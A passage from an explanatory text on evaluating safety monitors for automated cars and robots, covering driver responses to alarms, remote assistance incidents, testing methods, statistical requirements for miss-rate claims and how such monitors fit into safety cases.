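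A driver's reply to an alarm doesn't establish that they understand the hazard. In an example from *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026), a car approaching roadworks asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead, and the driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The driver may have understood the situation or may just be being polite. The car could ask which lane is open, but at 30 m/s it would travel 120 metres during a four-second exchange. In *Saliency-Based Attention Shifting*, Shleibik, Sinclair and Haring (2025) propose skipping the conversation and using markers on the windscreen to direct the driver's eyes to the hazard, but they have not yet built or tested the system.

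### When no alarm comes

If the monitor misses a danger, the driver has to notice it unaided. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Awareness to Intent* with 48 drivers who supervised an automated car in a simulated city. Six times, the car failed to respond to a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and gave no warning. Either the hazard or a clue to it was visible for at least eight seconds.

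The drivers did not take over in 32 (about 15%) of the 218 trials included in the results, out of 288 planned. When they did take over, it was on average only about 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. Drivers acted about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day, and about 1.1 seconds later when the hazard was hidden at first.

The simulation paused as soon as a driver braked or steered, and the researchers counted this as avoiding the hazard, so some of these drivers may still have crashed. At 50 km/h, a car covers 15 metres in 1.1 seconds and needs about 12 metres to stop on a dry road. Drivers who acted later than average would often have hit something unless they steered around it. All the drivers had also practised with one silent failure, so they knew the car could fail without warning. People who have driven for months without a failure would probably do worse.

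The experiment also tested whether a windscreen display helps. One group of drivers saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, another saw its planned path, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. The boxes made drivers feel better informed. Showing both raised trust by about 21 points (answers ranged from 0 to 91), even though the car kept failing. No display had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. The displays may have helped indirectly by improving situation awareness, according to the researchers' statistical model, but with only 12 drivers per display, the evidence is weak. Because showing both raised trust without clearly improving safety, it may lead drivers to rely on the car too much.

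### How unreliable alarms change behaviour

Psychologists distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means relaxing while it is silent. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) tested the expectation that false alarms damage only compliance and missed alarms damage only reliance. Thirty-two students performed a tracking task while watching for system faults, with the help of an automated alarm prone to either false alarms or misses.

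Misses mainly affected reliance, as expected. False alarms affected both compliance and reliance, and they harmed overall performance more than misses did. People who had learned to doubt the alarm responded to it less readily and spent more effort checking for faults when it was silent, which left less attention for the tracking task. The participants were students at a desk, with much less to lose than drivers, so the size of the effect may be different on the road. But the experiment suggests that false alarms can impair performance as well as annoy people.

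A more sensitive monitor could lose nearly all the benefit of its extra recall if false alarms lead drivers to ignore more alarms. The monitors discussed earlier had 85% recall with many false alarms or 56% with fewer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers act on 60% of alarms when most are false and on 90% when most are justified. They would then act in 0.85 × 0.60, or 51%, of dangerous situations at the setting with many false alarms, and in 0.56 × 0.90, or 50%, at the setting with fewer. When developers set a threshold by weighing missed dangers against false alarms, they should therefore include how each false alarm affects people's response to the next one.

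Automatic responses avoid this problem. A car can leave a longer gap in fog without relying on the driver to respond, so developers can use a sensitive threshold for adjusting the gap and speed, and a stricter one for requests to the driver.

### Learning when to ask

Unlike systems with a fixed threshold for making requests, competence-aware systems learn from how people have answered past requests. Connor Basich, Shlomo Zilberstein and colleagues introduced them in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) and tested them on robot delivery and automated driving problems.

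Some autonomous systems can vary how much autonomy they use for each action. They can leave the action to a person, ask for approval first, act while a person watches and can override them, or act alone. They use past approvals, refusals and overrides to estimate how the person is likely to react to each action in each situation. They then choose actions and levels of autonomy together to minimise the total expected cost, which includes the person's time.

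For the delivery robot from earlier, again with invented numbers, asking for approval to cross a street takes 2 units of the operator's time. Crossing while the operator watches takes 1 unit, plus 10 if the operator has to override. At quiet crossings, the operator has refused 2 of 50 requests, so the expected time for a supervised crossing is 1 + 0.04 × 10 = 1.4 units, and the robot should stop asking. Outside a school, the operator has refused 20 of 50, which raises the expected time to 1 + 0.40 × 10 = 5 units, so the robot should keep asking.

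Unlike the contextual monitors described so far, this approach uses a person's judgments about whether the system should act as labels, and collects them during normal operation. The system also chooses how much to involve a person, rather than choosing automatically between controllers. Basich and colleagues analyse the conditions under which the learned level of autonomy converges to the right level.

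The main weakness is that the system judges the robot's competence by the operator's approval. An operator who approves nearly everything, out of boredom or haste, teaches the robot to act alone. If the operator refuses because of something missing from the robot's inputs, such as children playing behind a hedge, the robot can't learn when the refusal applies. It will either ask at every similar crossing or treat the refusals as noise. Developers could protect against careless approvals by having a second person review a random sample, and by never letting the robot act alone in certain places, whatever it has learned.

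### A research car with a remote control centre

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines most of the responses in one design with two monitors. The function monitor compares what several perception systems detect in a zone around the car, which grows and bends with the car's speed and steering. If one system disagrees with the majority, the car ignores that system. The anomaly monitor looks for objects or behaviour unlike the training data. When it finds any, the car is supposed to switch to a simpler perception method that groups laser measurements into shapes by fixed rules.

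If the car can't resolve a problem by itself, it alerts a remote control centre. An operator there can change the driving mode, order an emergency stop, drive the car remotely or send someone to it. Responsibility returns to the car only after the operator confirms that the problem is over.

Aslam and colleagues tested the monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one test, they fixed a poster of a car to a box. The camera system classified the poster as a truck and the laser system did not recognise a vehicle, so the function monitor raised an alarm and the car made an emergency stop. With only two systems, a majority vote could not settle the disagreement. In another test, a person lay in the road. The anomaly monitor raised an alarm because the training data contained no people lying down, and the car stopped.

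The researchers then trained the perception system on that recording and repeated the test. This time the system recognised the person, and there was no anomaly alarm or emergency stop. The researchers present this as an improvement, but it is one only if the car then stops for the person in the normal way, and the paper doesn't report whether it did. Recognising the person in almost the same scene is also little evidence that the system would recognise other people in other positions.

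The tests were qualitative, so they did not measure the rate of missed or false alarms. Aslam and colleagues tested each monitor separately and have not yet validated the switch to the simpler perception method. The design is a useful plan for connecting alarms to responses, but the tests show only that two alarms could stop a car in staged situations.

### Remote assistance in deployed fleets

Robotaxi companies use remote agents every day. The agents usually answer questions or suggest a route, while the car does the steering and braking. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice not control*. That is one agent for about 43 cars.

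*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes how seven companies in the United States answered the office's questions. None would disclose how often its cars need help, so outsiders can't calculate how busy the agents are. The average one-way communication delay ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds among the companies that gave figures. Waymo's was 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those overseas.

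The report treats these delays as a serious danger, citing research that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. That is a reasonable concern for Tesla, whose remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. The delay matters much less when staff only give advice, because an operator might need six seconds to understand the scene. A car travelling at 30 m/s covers 180 metres in that time, compared with 7.5 metres during a 250-millisecond delay. An agent is therefore of little use in a sudden emergency, however good the connection is. In Santa Monica, all the agent's actions that the NTSB describes came after the collision, starting with a call to emergency services.

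Remote driving also introduces errors. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) analysed about 14,300 kilometres of driving in Las Vegas by 25 trainee remote drivers, each with a safety driver in the car. The safety drivers had to step in 183 times, or about once every 78 kilometres, because of the remote drivers' mistakes, such as drifting out of the lane or braking too late. The driving took place in daylight and dry weather, on streets with speed limits of up to 35 miles per hour.

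Interventions became much rarer over the drivers' first 400 kilometres of experience and then levelled off. Some of the improvement may come from weaker drivers leaving, since only 16 of the 25 drivers contributed data at the highest level of experience. Even so, a company that relies on remote driving as a fallback should not give the job to beginners.

### A correct question and a wrong answer

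On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended, so the law required traffic to stop. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. These are the preliminary findings of NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

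The car stopped, correctly identified what was uncertain, and sent a clear question to a human, whose answer then made a safe situation dangerous. A test that only counted alarms would still have recorded a correct alarm.

The investigators have not yet explained the mistake. In its report, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. Neither seems likely to be the main explanation. Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences applies to its overseas agents, and this agent was in Michigan, where Waymo's average delay is 150 milliseconds, shorter than for agents overseas. Four other drivers had passed the bus before the agent answered, and they may have influenced the agent, but that is speculation.

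All seven companies told the senator's office that their cars would reject dangerous advice, but this car followed it, even though it had been unsure enough to stop. One remedy is to treat the agent's two possible answers differently. The car could act on "Yes, it is a school bus" at once, because the worst result is a needless wait. It could require a second agent to confirm a "No" whenever its cameras still detect flashing lights or a stop arm. This would take more of the agents' time, but school buses are a small part of a day's driving.

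### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. It also reports that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog for the remote agents, and that the resulting delays in some cases added to the congestion.

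The city described worse disruption. More than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, which summarised a public hearing in March 2026. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and stalled cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The surge also slowed the Waymo hotline that emergency services needed to get cars moved.

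At the hearing, Waymo would not say how long the cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it had for its fleet, so it is unclear how many of the 1,500 were waiting for an answer and how many were stuck in traffic. By a rough calculation, 70 agents, the number on duty worldwide two months later, could answer 140 requests a minute if each took 30 seconds. That is plenty when requests are scattered, but if 1,000 cars sent requests at the same moment, the last one would wait about seven minutes, probably at a junction.

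Staffing based on the average number of requests fails here because the requests had a common cause. Each car followed a sensible rule for a single broken traffic light, and one car waiting for confirmation would have done little harm. Together, the waiting cars blocked the streets and, in some places, one another. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that agents may have to free particular cars before others can move, which is difficult if they handle each request separately.

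Waymo's main remedy is to give the cars more context. They now receive information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively", and Waymo told the hearing that it had also introduced a system for prioritizing problems. The added context should shorten the queue, since a dark traffic light is much easier to interpret when the whole district is known to have lost power. But it also removes a human check at many junctions when drivers and pedestrians are behaving unpredictably. Waymo's account doesn't include figures on how often the agents' answers had prevented a mistake, which are needed to judge the tradeoff.

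Information about power cuts won't help with the next common cause, which may be a flood or a faulty software update. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand some proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could bring down the mobile network as well as the traffic lights. Several companies' cars pull over when they lose contact with their agents. This works for one car on an ordinary day, but after an earthquake hundreds might need a free stretch of kerb at once, and no one could help those that didn't find one.

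## Testing the monitor before use

A monitor can do well on recorded data and still fail in use. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) review monitors for perception in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, and call for tests of whether the monitor keeps the system out of dangerous states, leaves it available to do its job and runs fast enough on the onboard hardware. No single test covers all of this, so developers need several, starting with those that are cheap and can't hurt anyone.

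### Four tests, in order

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Whether the monitor separates dangerous moments from harmless ones | What would have happened after an alarm |
| Simulation with the response connected | Whether the alarm and the response together prevent harm | How often the same dangers and errors occur in reality |
| Silent operation on the real system | False alarms per hour, delays and missing inputs | Whether the response works |
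| Supervised use | How the real system and the people around it react to alarms | Rare dangers, and what would happen without the supervisor |

Developers first test a monitor on recorded data because they can try hundreds of versions on the same drives, but the recording stays the same whatever the monitor does. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, studied this limitation in networks that drive cars. Large errors on recorded images always led to severe safety violations in simulation, but the simulations also revealed many violations that the recorded images had not. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains that small errors accumulate while the network is driving. They can't accumulate in a recording because each new image shows the car where the original driver steered it.

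*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares the published scores of eight driving systems on recorded data and in simulation. The overall rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The collision score on recorded data predicted success in simulation much less well, with a correlation of 0.45. Eight systems are too few to settle the matter, but the collision result is relevant to safety monitors because they are meant to help prevent collisions.

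In simulation, developers can run the same situation with and without the monitor if the simulator reproduces it exactly. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors for simulated robot arms by saving the simulation's complete state at regular intervals and restarting from those saves with different responses. In a first check, all 3,000 restarts reproduced the original arm movements exactly. A stricter check found that some restarts had the wrong simulated sensor noise, so the researchers corrected the program and repeated those runs. Even a perfect replay includes the simulator's errors, such as unrealistic rain.

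In silent operation, the monitor runs on the real system and logs its alarms, but nothing responds to them. This gives the first trustworthy false-alarm rate. *CG-MambaNet* (2026), which predicts epileptic seizures from brain signals, also distinguishes the false-alarm rate on recordings from the rate a patient would experience. It describes its own rate as a retrospective result on recordings, even though its predictor uses only signals available at each moment.

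Misses are harder to measure in silent operation because the correct answers aren't available on board. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that developers must record everything and label it later. Reviewing only the alarms would not reveal the misses. Suppose reviewers confirm that 200 alarms were justified, then check a random 1% of the time when the monitor raised no alarm and find three more dangers. The monitor probably missed about 300 dangers, so its recall is around 40%, although counting only the 203 known dangers would suggest 99%. Because the estimate is based on only three observed misses, the true recall could be anywhere from about 20% to 75%.

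In supervised use, the alarm triggers the response on the real system while a person stands ready to step in. This can reveal side effects that nobody simulated, such as other drivers overtaking a car that keeps slowing down. The supervisor also prevents some failures that the test would otherwise have revealed, so the developers have to replay each intervention in simulation, as they did when labelling takeovers.

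### Scoring events instead of images

Many published scores treat every camera image as a separate test, which can be misleading, as Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) show in *EvoEye*. They ran Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in a simulator and set each monitor to raise false alarms on about 5% of harmless images. SelfOracle, the image-rebuilding monitor described earlier, raised an alarm on at least one image in the three seconds before 97.3% of highway collisions. When they required ten alarms in a row, which takes about half a second, it caught only 12.0%. Their own monitor, which reads the messages that pass between the parts of the driving software, caught fewer collisions than SelfOracle when one alarm was enough (81.3%) but more when ten in a row were required (34.7%).

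The 97.3% is almost meaningless. There were about 59 images in the last three seconds before each collision, so a monitor that raised alarms on a random 5% of images would raise at least one before 95% of collisions (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). The 5% false-positive rate is also hard to interpret because it could mean a few long false alarms an hour or thousands of brief ones.

Counting events avoids both problems. *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (2026) gives clear rules for doing this, although for fusion reactors, where the hot plasma can suddenly become unstable. An alarm counts as a success only if it comes at least a set time before the event, and only one alarm per event can count. Late alarms, repeated alarms and alarms during normal operation count as false. The paper also reports false alarms per 24 hours of normal operation, which an operator can understand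 without knowing how often the monitor takes measurements.

Average lead time can also mislead, because it leaves out every event the monitor missed. If a monitor catches five dangers three seconds ahead and another five one second ahead, its average lead time is two seconds. A worse monitor that catches the first five equally early but misses the other five averages three seconds. A better measure is the share of all events that the monitor flags early enough for the intended response.

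In Cheng and colleagues' highway tests with Apollo, their monitor warned of collisions an average of 2.3 seconds ahead and SelfOracle 1.1 seconds ahead, counting only the collisions each one caught. Both times are shorter than the average driver's response time of about 2.7 seconds, so these warnings would be more useful for automatic braking than for alerting a driver.

### Safety gained, hazard remaining and availability lost

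Counting events still doesn't show whether the alarms did any good. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define the three measures introduced earlier by what happens to the whole system, averaged over the test runs:

- safety gain = harm without the monitor − harm with it
- residual hazard = harm with the monitor − harm with perfect perception
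- availability cost = work done without the monitor − work done with it

Suppose the delivery robot from earlier attempts 20 street crossings in simulation, once without its monitor and once with it. These results are invented.

| Crossings | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Crosses safely | No alarm, crosses safely |
| 3 | Crosses safely | False alarm, never sets off |
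| 1 | Crosses safely | False alarm, stops in the road and a bicycle hits it |
| 2 | Collision | Alarm, stops in time |
| 1 | Collision | Alarm too late, collision |

The robot collides in three of 20 crossings without the monitor, a rate of 0.15, and in two of 20 with it, a rate of 0.10, so the safety gain is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. If a robot with perfect perception would never collide, the residual hazard is 0.10. The robot completes 17 crossings without the monitor and 13 with it, so the availability cost is 0.85 − 0.65 = 0.20.

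The monitor raised an alarm in all three dangerous crossings, but one of those alarms was useless, and a false alarm caused a new collision. A test that only counted alarms would show a safety gain of 0.15 and no residual hazard, which is much better than the actual result.

Guerin and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested a monitor on a simulated city street where a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The monitor checked for low image contrast and for objects that appeared implausibly, and stopped the car when it detected either. The researchers ran 53 simulations with faults such as smoke, glare and damaged pixels.

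| How they scored the monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time in whole runs | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three quarters of the errors and seldom interfered when scored by image, but when scored by run it prevented half of the accidents and removed 80% of the driving time. The car lost so much driving time partly because it never set off again after an alarm, so one false alarm early in a run counted against all the remaining images. A car that could resume driving would lose less. The safety figures are rough, since they imply only eight accidents, of which the monitor prevented four. The simulated car also stopped instantly, which a real car can't do.

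In one test, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site, and rejecting a good site could itself be dangerous because there might not be another. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when each candidate site was scored separately, but 0.108 in a comparison of the sites the drone finally chose. On some images the gain was negative.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

In April 2026, Dario and colleagues used the same measures to compare three kinds of monitor on the task of finding the runway in images from an aircraft's camera. The aircraft needs the runway's position in the image to work out its own position. They trained a small object-detection network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images, meaning that it missed the runway, drew its outline too inaccurately or reported a runway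 that wasn't there.

The design-domain monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the limits for a normal approach. The out-of-distribution monitor compared four simple properties of the image, such as brightness and amount of edges, with those of the training images. The out-of-model-scope monitor examined the network's last internal layer and rejected patterns unlike those that had accompanied correct detections. The last column of the table is derived from the published figures.

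| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of rejections that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | |
| Design domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| Out of distribution | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Out of model scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| Design domain and model scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

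Together the monitors caught almost half of the errors, about twice as many as any one alone. They also needlessly rejected 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues see the gains as evidence that the three kinds of monitor complement one another, but they call the availability insufficient for safety-critical use.

The results are weaker than they look. A monitor that rejected images at random would be right 20% of the time, and the design-domain and out-of-distribution monitors hardly did better. Only the out-of-model-scope monitor clearly recognised errors. With all three running, the network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted, compared with 20.2% with no monitor at all. The added gains don't show much either, because three unrelated monitors with the same individual results would together have reached a safety gain of about 0.102, slightly more than the 0.097 in the test.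 (The design-domain monitor's main job is to enforce the approach limits, not to predict errors.)

In another experiment, Dario and colleagues added blur, fog, noise or extra brightness to the test images. The out-of-distribution monitor now caught every error on noisy images, but with the mildest noise it did so by rejecting nearly all of them, including the 68% that the network had handled correctly. The out-of-model-scope monitor caught only 6% of the errors under medium and heavy noise. They see this as another reason to put the out-of-distribution check first. All these scores are for single images, so they don't show how many landings the aircraft would have completed or abandoned.

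### Comparing the monitor with doing nothing

A useful monitor has to do better than simple alternatives, including having no monitor. In the robot-arm tests of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, the monitors did better on the usual measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons. But when an alarm made the robot stop and start the task again, none of 15 comparisons showed that using a monitor led to smaller losses than never intervening.

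Their figures for one robot show why. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 137 would fail by running out of time. A monitor that raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress would catch 121 of these, but on average more than halfway through, so each early stop would save time worth only 0.09 of a reset. The total saving is about 11 resets. Each false alarm wastes the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because the robot also has to repeat work that was going well. The saving would therefore offset only nine false alarms among the 863 successful attempts, or 1%. The monitor's actual rate was 7.25%, or 63 false alarms. By the same measure, a rule that stopped every attempt still running at step 168 did far better than this monitor, and almost the same as never intervening.

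This result depends on every failure in the study being a timeout, which meant that an alarm could save time but not prevent damage. If each failure also did damage equivalent to ten resets, and each alarm prevented it, the same calculation would allow a false-alarm rate of about 50%. How the robot responds to an alarm also matters. Only 14 of 66 failed attempts contained a moment from which the robot would probably have succeeded at least half the time by carrying on. That number rose to 33 with a scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, let go of any object it was holding and pulled back.

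It also helps to compare a monitor with one that raises alarms at random. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Weiss and Trapp (2025) built a contextual monitor that uses the weather, type of street, time of day and image quality to predict when an object detector will miss something. They compared it with several other learned monitors and with random alarms. Two of the learned monitors were no better than random alarms at catching the detector's errors.

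Salvi and colleagues found that their own monitor kept the system available but caught only about 4% of the errors. They still conclude that it improves safety without reducing availability. When they counted only dangerous errors, such as missing a stopped car directly ahead, the monitor's safety gain was zero, but there were only about 11 of these errors, too few for a reliable comparison. The figures are also inconsistent. For the same detector and images, safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, but in the main comparison the totals range from 0.40 to 0.47.

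### How many dangerous situations a claim needs

Suppose a monitor detects every danger in a test. If its true miss rate is m, the probability of no misses in n independent situations is (1 − m)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, a developer needs enough situations to bring this probability down to 5% for a monitor with a miss rate of exactly 1%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n = 299.

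A single miss raises the number of test situations needed to 473. A claim that the miss rate is below 5% needs only 59 situations without a miss, while a claim that it is below 0.1% needs 2,995.

The number of operating hours depends on how common the situation is. The example below uses invented rates for the delivery robot and a fleet of 100 robots, each working ten hours a day.

| Situation | How often one robot meets it | Hours to meet 299 | Time for the fleet |
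|---|---|---|---|
| A car reversing across the pavement | Every 5 hours | 1,495 | A day and a half |
| A child running in front of the robot in the road | Every 2,000 hours | 598,000 | About 20 months |

Claims about false alarms take much less time to test, because ordinary operation provides the evidence. About 300 hours without a false alarm support a claim that the rate is below one per 100 hours.

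Most published tests are much too small to support a claim of a 1% miss rate. The Apollo tests contained 25 collisions on the highway and 92 at a junction. Even if a monitor had caught all of them, the results would only have supported miss rates below about 11% on the highway and 3% at the junction.

The situations also have to be independent. The robot-arm tests used 481 variations of only ten basic tasks. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues allowed for this, the upper end of their estimate of the extra resets due to the monitor doubled, from 0.14 to 0.28 per completed task. Similarly, 299 simulations of a child running out from behind the same parked van are closer to one independent situation than to 299.

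A simulator can produce 299 varied situations in an afternoon, but the resulting claim applies only to the simulator's mix of situations. If developers fix the monitor after a miss, they can't count the earlier successes, because those came from a different version.

### Errors that make a monitor look better than it is

| Error | Why it helps the score | Sign of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates in the training and test data | The monitor has already learned from almost the same scene | The score falls when the test uses new places, days or runs |
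| Tuning on the test cases | The settings fit the accidents of those cases | The false-alarm rate jumps on new data |
| Only staged anomalies | Artificial faults are unusually obvious | The monitor catches staged faults but few ordinary errors |
| Inputs that contain the answer | The monitor can respond to the outcome or to a person's reaction | A trivial rule scores just as well |
| No change to the monitor after an update to the system | The old test results describe a system that no longer exists | Alarms and errors no longer occur in the same conditions |

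Dario and colleagues kept all images of each runway in the same part of the data, because a random split would have put nearly identical images in both the training data and the data they used for checking.

Developers should choose the threshold on separate data and then keep it fixed, as the fusion-reactor study did. They should still expect the false-alarm rate to change. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set their robot monitors to a false-alarm rate of 5% on one set of attempts. On new attempts, the rate was about 7% for the monitor that checked for progress. It averaged 26.5% for a monitor that used the network's internal activity and was tested on new tasks.

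Choosing test cases by the original monitor's results can exaggerate the benefit of retraining. Cheng and colleagues improved their Apollo monitor by simulating more of the situations it got wrong and retraining it. They then tested it on collisions that the original version had missed. On these highway cases, F1 rose from 0.37 to 0.52, but the original version was bound to do badly on a test made up of its own failures. Retraining on random situations also raised the score, to 0.41. On the complete test set, F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.33 on the highway and barely improved at the junction.

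Testers often use staged anomalies because real ones are rare. Ferreira and colleagues describe the usual methods, such as mixing in pictures from another dataset or adding artificial noise. In the landing study, the out-of-distribution monitor caught every error on noisy images but was not useful on ordinary ones.

Some inputs contain the answer the monitor is supposed to predict, such as the driver's pedal signals in BATON or the length of a recording. In the robot attempts studied by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, every failure lasted exactly 220 steps, so counting steps alone separated failures from successes perfectly. When they used only the early part of each attempt, the progress monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

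### Retesting after an update

Guerin and colleagues warn that a monitor's test results apply only to the model and operating conditions tested. For example, an update might make a car's vision system better in rain but worse at dusk. A monitor trained on the old system's errors would then keep raising alarms in rain, most of them now needless, and raise none at dusk. A monitor that reads the network's internal activity could fail more completely, because retraining can change what each internal signal represents.

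After each update, developers should therefore relabel the old recordings using the new system's errors, then retrain the monitor or at least reset its threshold. They should then repeat the simulations with and without the monitor, and run it silently for a period. Comparing alarms and errors by context matters more than comparing totals, because the extra alarms in rain and the missing ones at dusk could cancel out. The contextual monitor of Salvi and colleagues is easier to update because it can learn from new data without starting again, but it also needs testing after every such change.

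The surroundings can change even if the software doesn't. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, review 136 works and distinguish data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the relationship between the inputs and the right answer changes. For the delivery robot, new streetlights would be data drift, while a new law giving it priority at crossings would be concept drift, because the same street would call for a different decision. Correct answers are often unavailable during operation, so companies tend to watch for changes in the inputs instead. Those changes can show when to retest the monitor but not whether it still works, so Ferreira and colleagues recommend recording and labelling new data periodically.

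Frequent updates also limit what developers can claim about how well the monitor detects rare dangers. If the delivery company updates its robots every month, the fleet of 100 will meet about 15 children running into the road between updates. Even if the monitor detects all 15, that supports only the claim that its miss rate is below about 18%.

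## How much of a safety case can rest on the monitor

Tests support narrow claims, for example that a monitor misses fewer than 5% of the children who run into the road. Before putting a robot or car into service, developers have to combine many such claims into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in stated conditions. A contextual monitor can support part of that argument, but often less of it than its test results suggest, because the monitor may fail in the same situations as the system it monitors.

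### From observing the context to a completed response

Suppose the delivery robot's makers argue that its occasional bad driving near schools is acceptable because the monitor will raise an alarm and the robot will stop. That argument depends on at least five claims. The percentages below are invented, and each is a share of the dangerous cases in which all the claims above it held.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Holds in |
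|---|---|---|
| The inputs describe the context well enough | Comparison with video that people have labelled | 95% |
| The monitor raises an alarm | Recorded dangers that played no part in training | 90% |
| The alarm comes early enough | Lead time for each event | 90% |
| The robot or its operator starts the right response | Logs of operators' answers and lost connections | 95% |
| The response prevents the harm | Closed-loop simulation and supervised trials | 95% |

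All five claims hold in about 69% of dangerous cases (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95), so a developer who quoted only the monitor's 90% would overstate its benefit. In Austin, the fourth claim failed when a remote agent wrongly answered a Waymo car's query about a school bus.

The safety case must also show that false alarms do less harm than correct alarms prevent, and that every claim still holds after a software update.

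### Shared blind spots

Suppose a car's driving system fails about ten times in 10,000 hours. If its monitor misses 10% of dangers whether or not the system fails, about one of those ten failures goes unflagged. If the monitor misses 60% of the cases in which the system fails, about six of the ten go unflagged.

A monitor can miss a much larger share of the driving system's actual failures than of the dangers in a test. Suppose a tenth of the driving takes place in fog, and the monitor misses 60% of dangers in fog and about 4% in clear weather. In a test with dangers spread evenly over the hours, it misses about 10%. But if the driving system fails only in fog, the monitor misses 60% of the failures. If the system fails once per 1,000 hours, a developer who multiplies that rate by 10% to estimate how often the monitor will miss a failure gets a figure that is six times too low.

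Real miss rates also depend heavily on the cause of failure. SelfOracle, for example, missed a much larger share of failures caused by faulty networks in sunshine than of failures caused by extreme weather.

The safety case needs to show how often the monitor misses the system's own failures. Developers can estimate this by replaying recorded failures, but a good system has few. If the monitor misses 2 of 20, its true miss rate could be as high as 28%.

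### Separate sensors, data and designs

One remedy is to give the monitor its own sensors. If the car steers by camera and the monitor uses radar, glare won't blind both. But redundant components can still share software, communication links, calibration or a power supply, according to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems. Separate sensors also don't help if a parked van hides a child from all of them.

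Separate training data would stop the monitor from learning the same accidental patterns as the driving network, but two collections of ordinary drives may both lack examples of overturned lorries. The monitor can also learn errors from its labels, as when the delivery robot's own detector is used to label which moments are dangerous.

Developers can also combine different designs, such as written rules alongside a neural network. This helps with weaknesses peculiar to neural networks, but if the specification omits something, such as wheelchair users, two teams working from it will both omit it. Separately designed parts can also fit together badly. A monitor might raise its alarm 20 metres from an obstacle because the fallback controller can stop the vehicle in that distance, but the controller's designers assumed a dry road.

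Even a rare cause of failure limits what a monitor can achieve if it also makes the monitor miss the failure. If one failure in ten has such a cause, at least one failure in 10,000 hours goes unflagged in the example, however well the monitor does on the other nine. Finding and removing the shared cause then helps more than improving the monitor's general accuracy.

### Estimating failures by situation

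A single average failure rate would hide the problem with fog. *CUBICS*, published in August 2026, divides the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keeps a separate record for each. It estimates the reliability of one component at a time, for example a pedestrian detector. If the detector has succeeded r times and failed s times in a situation, then with the default settings

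estimated success rate = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), and uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

With no data, the estimate is 50% and the uncertainty is 1. As records accumulate, the estimate approaches the observed success rate and the uncertainty approaches 0.

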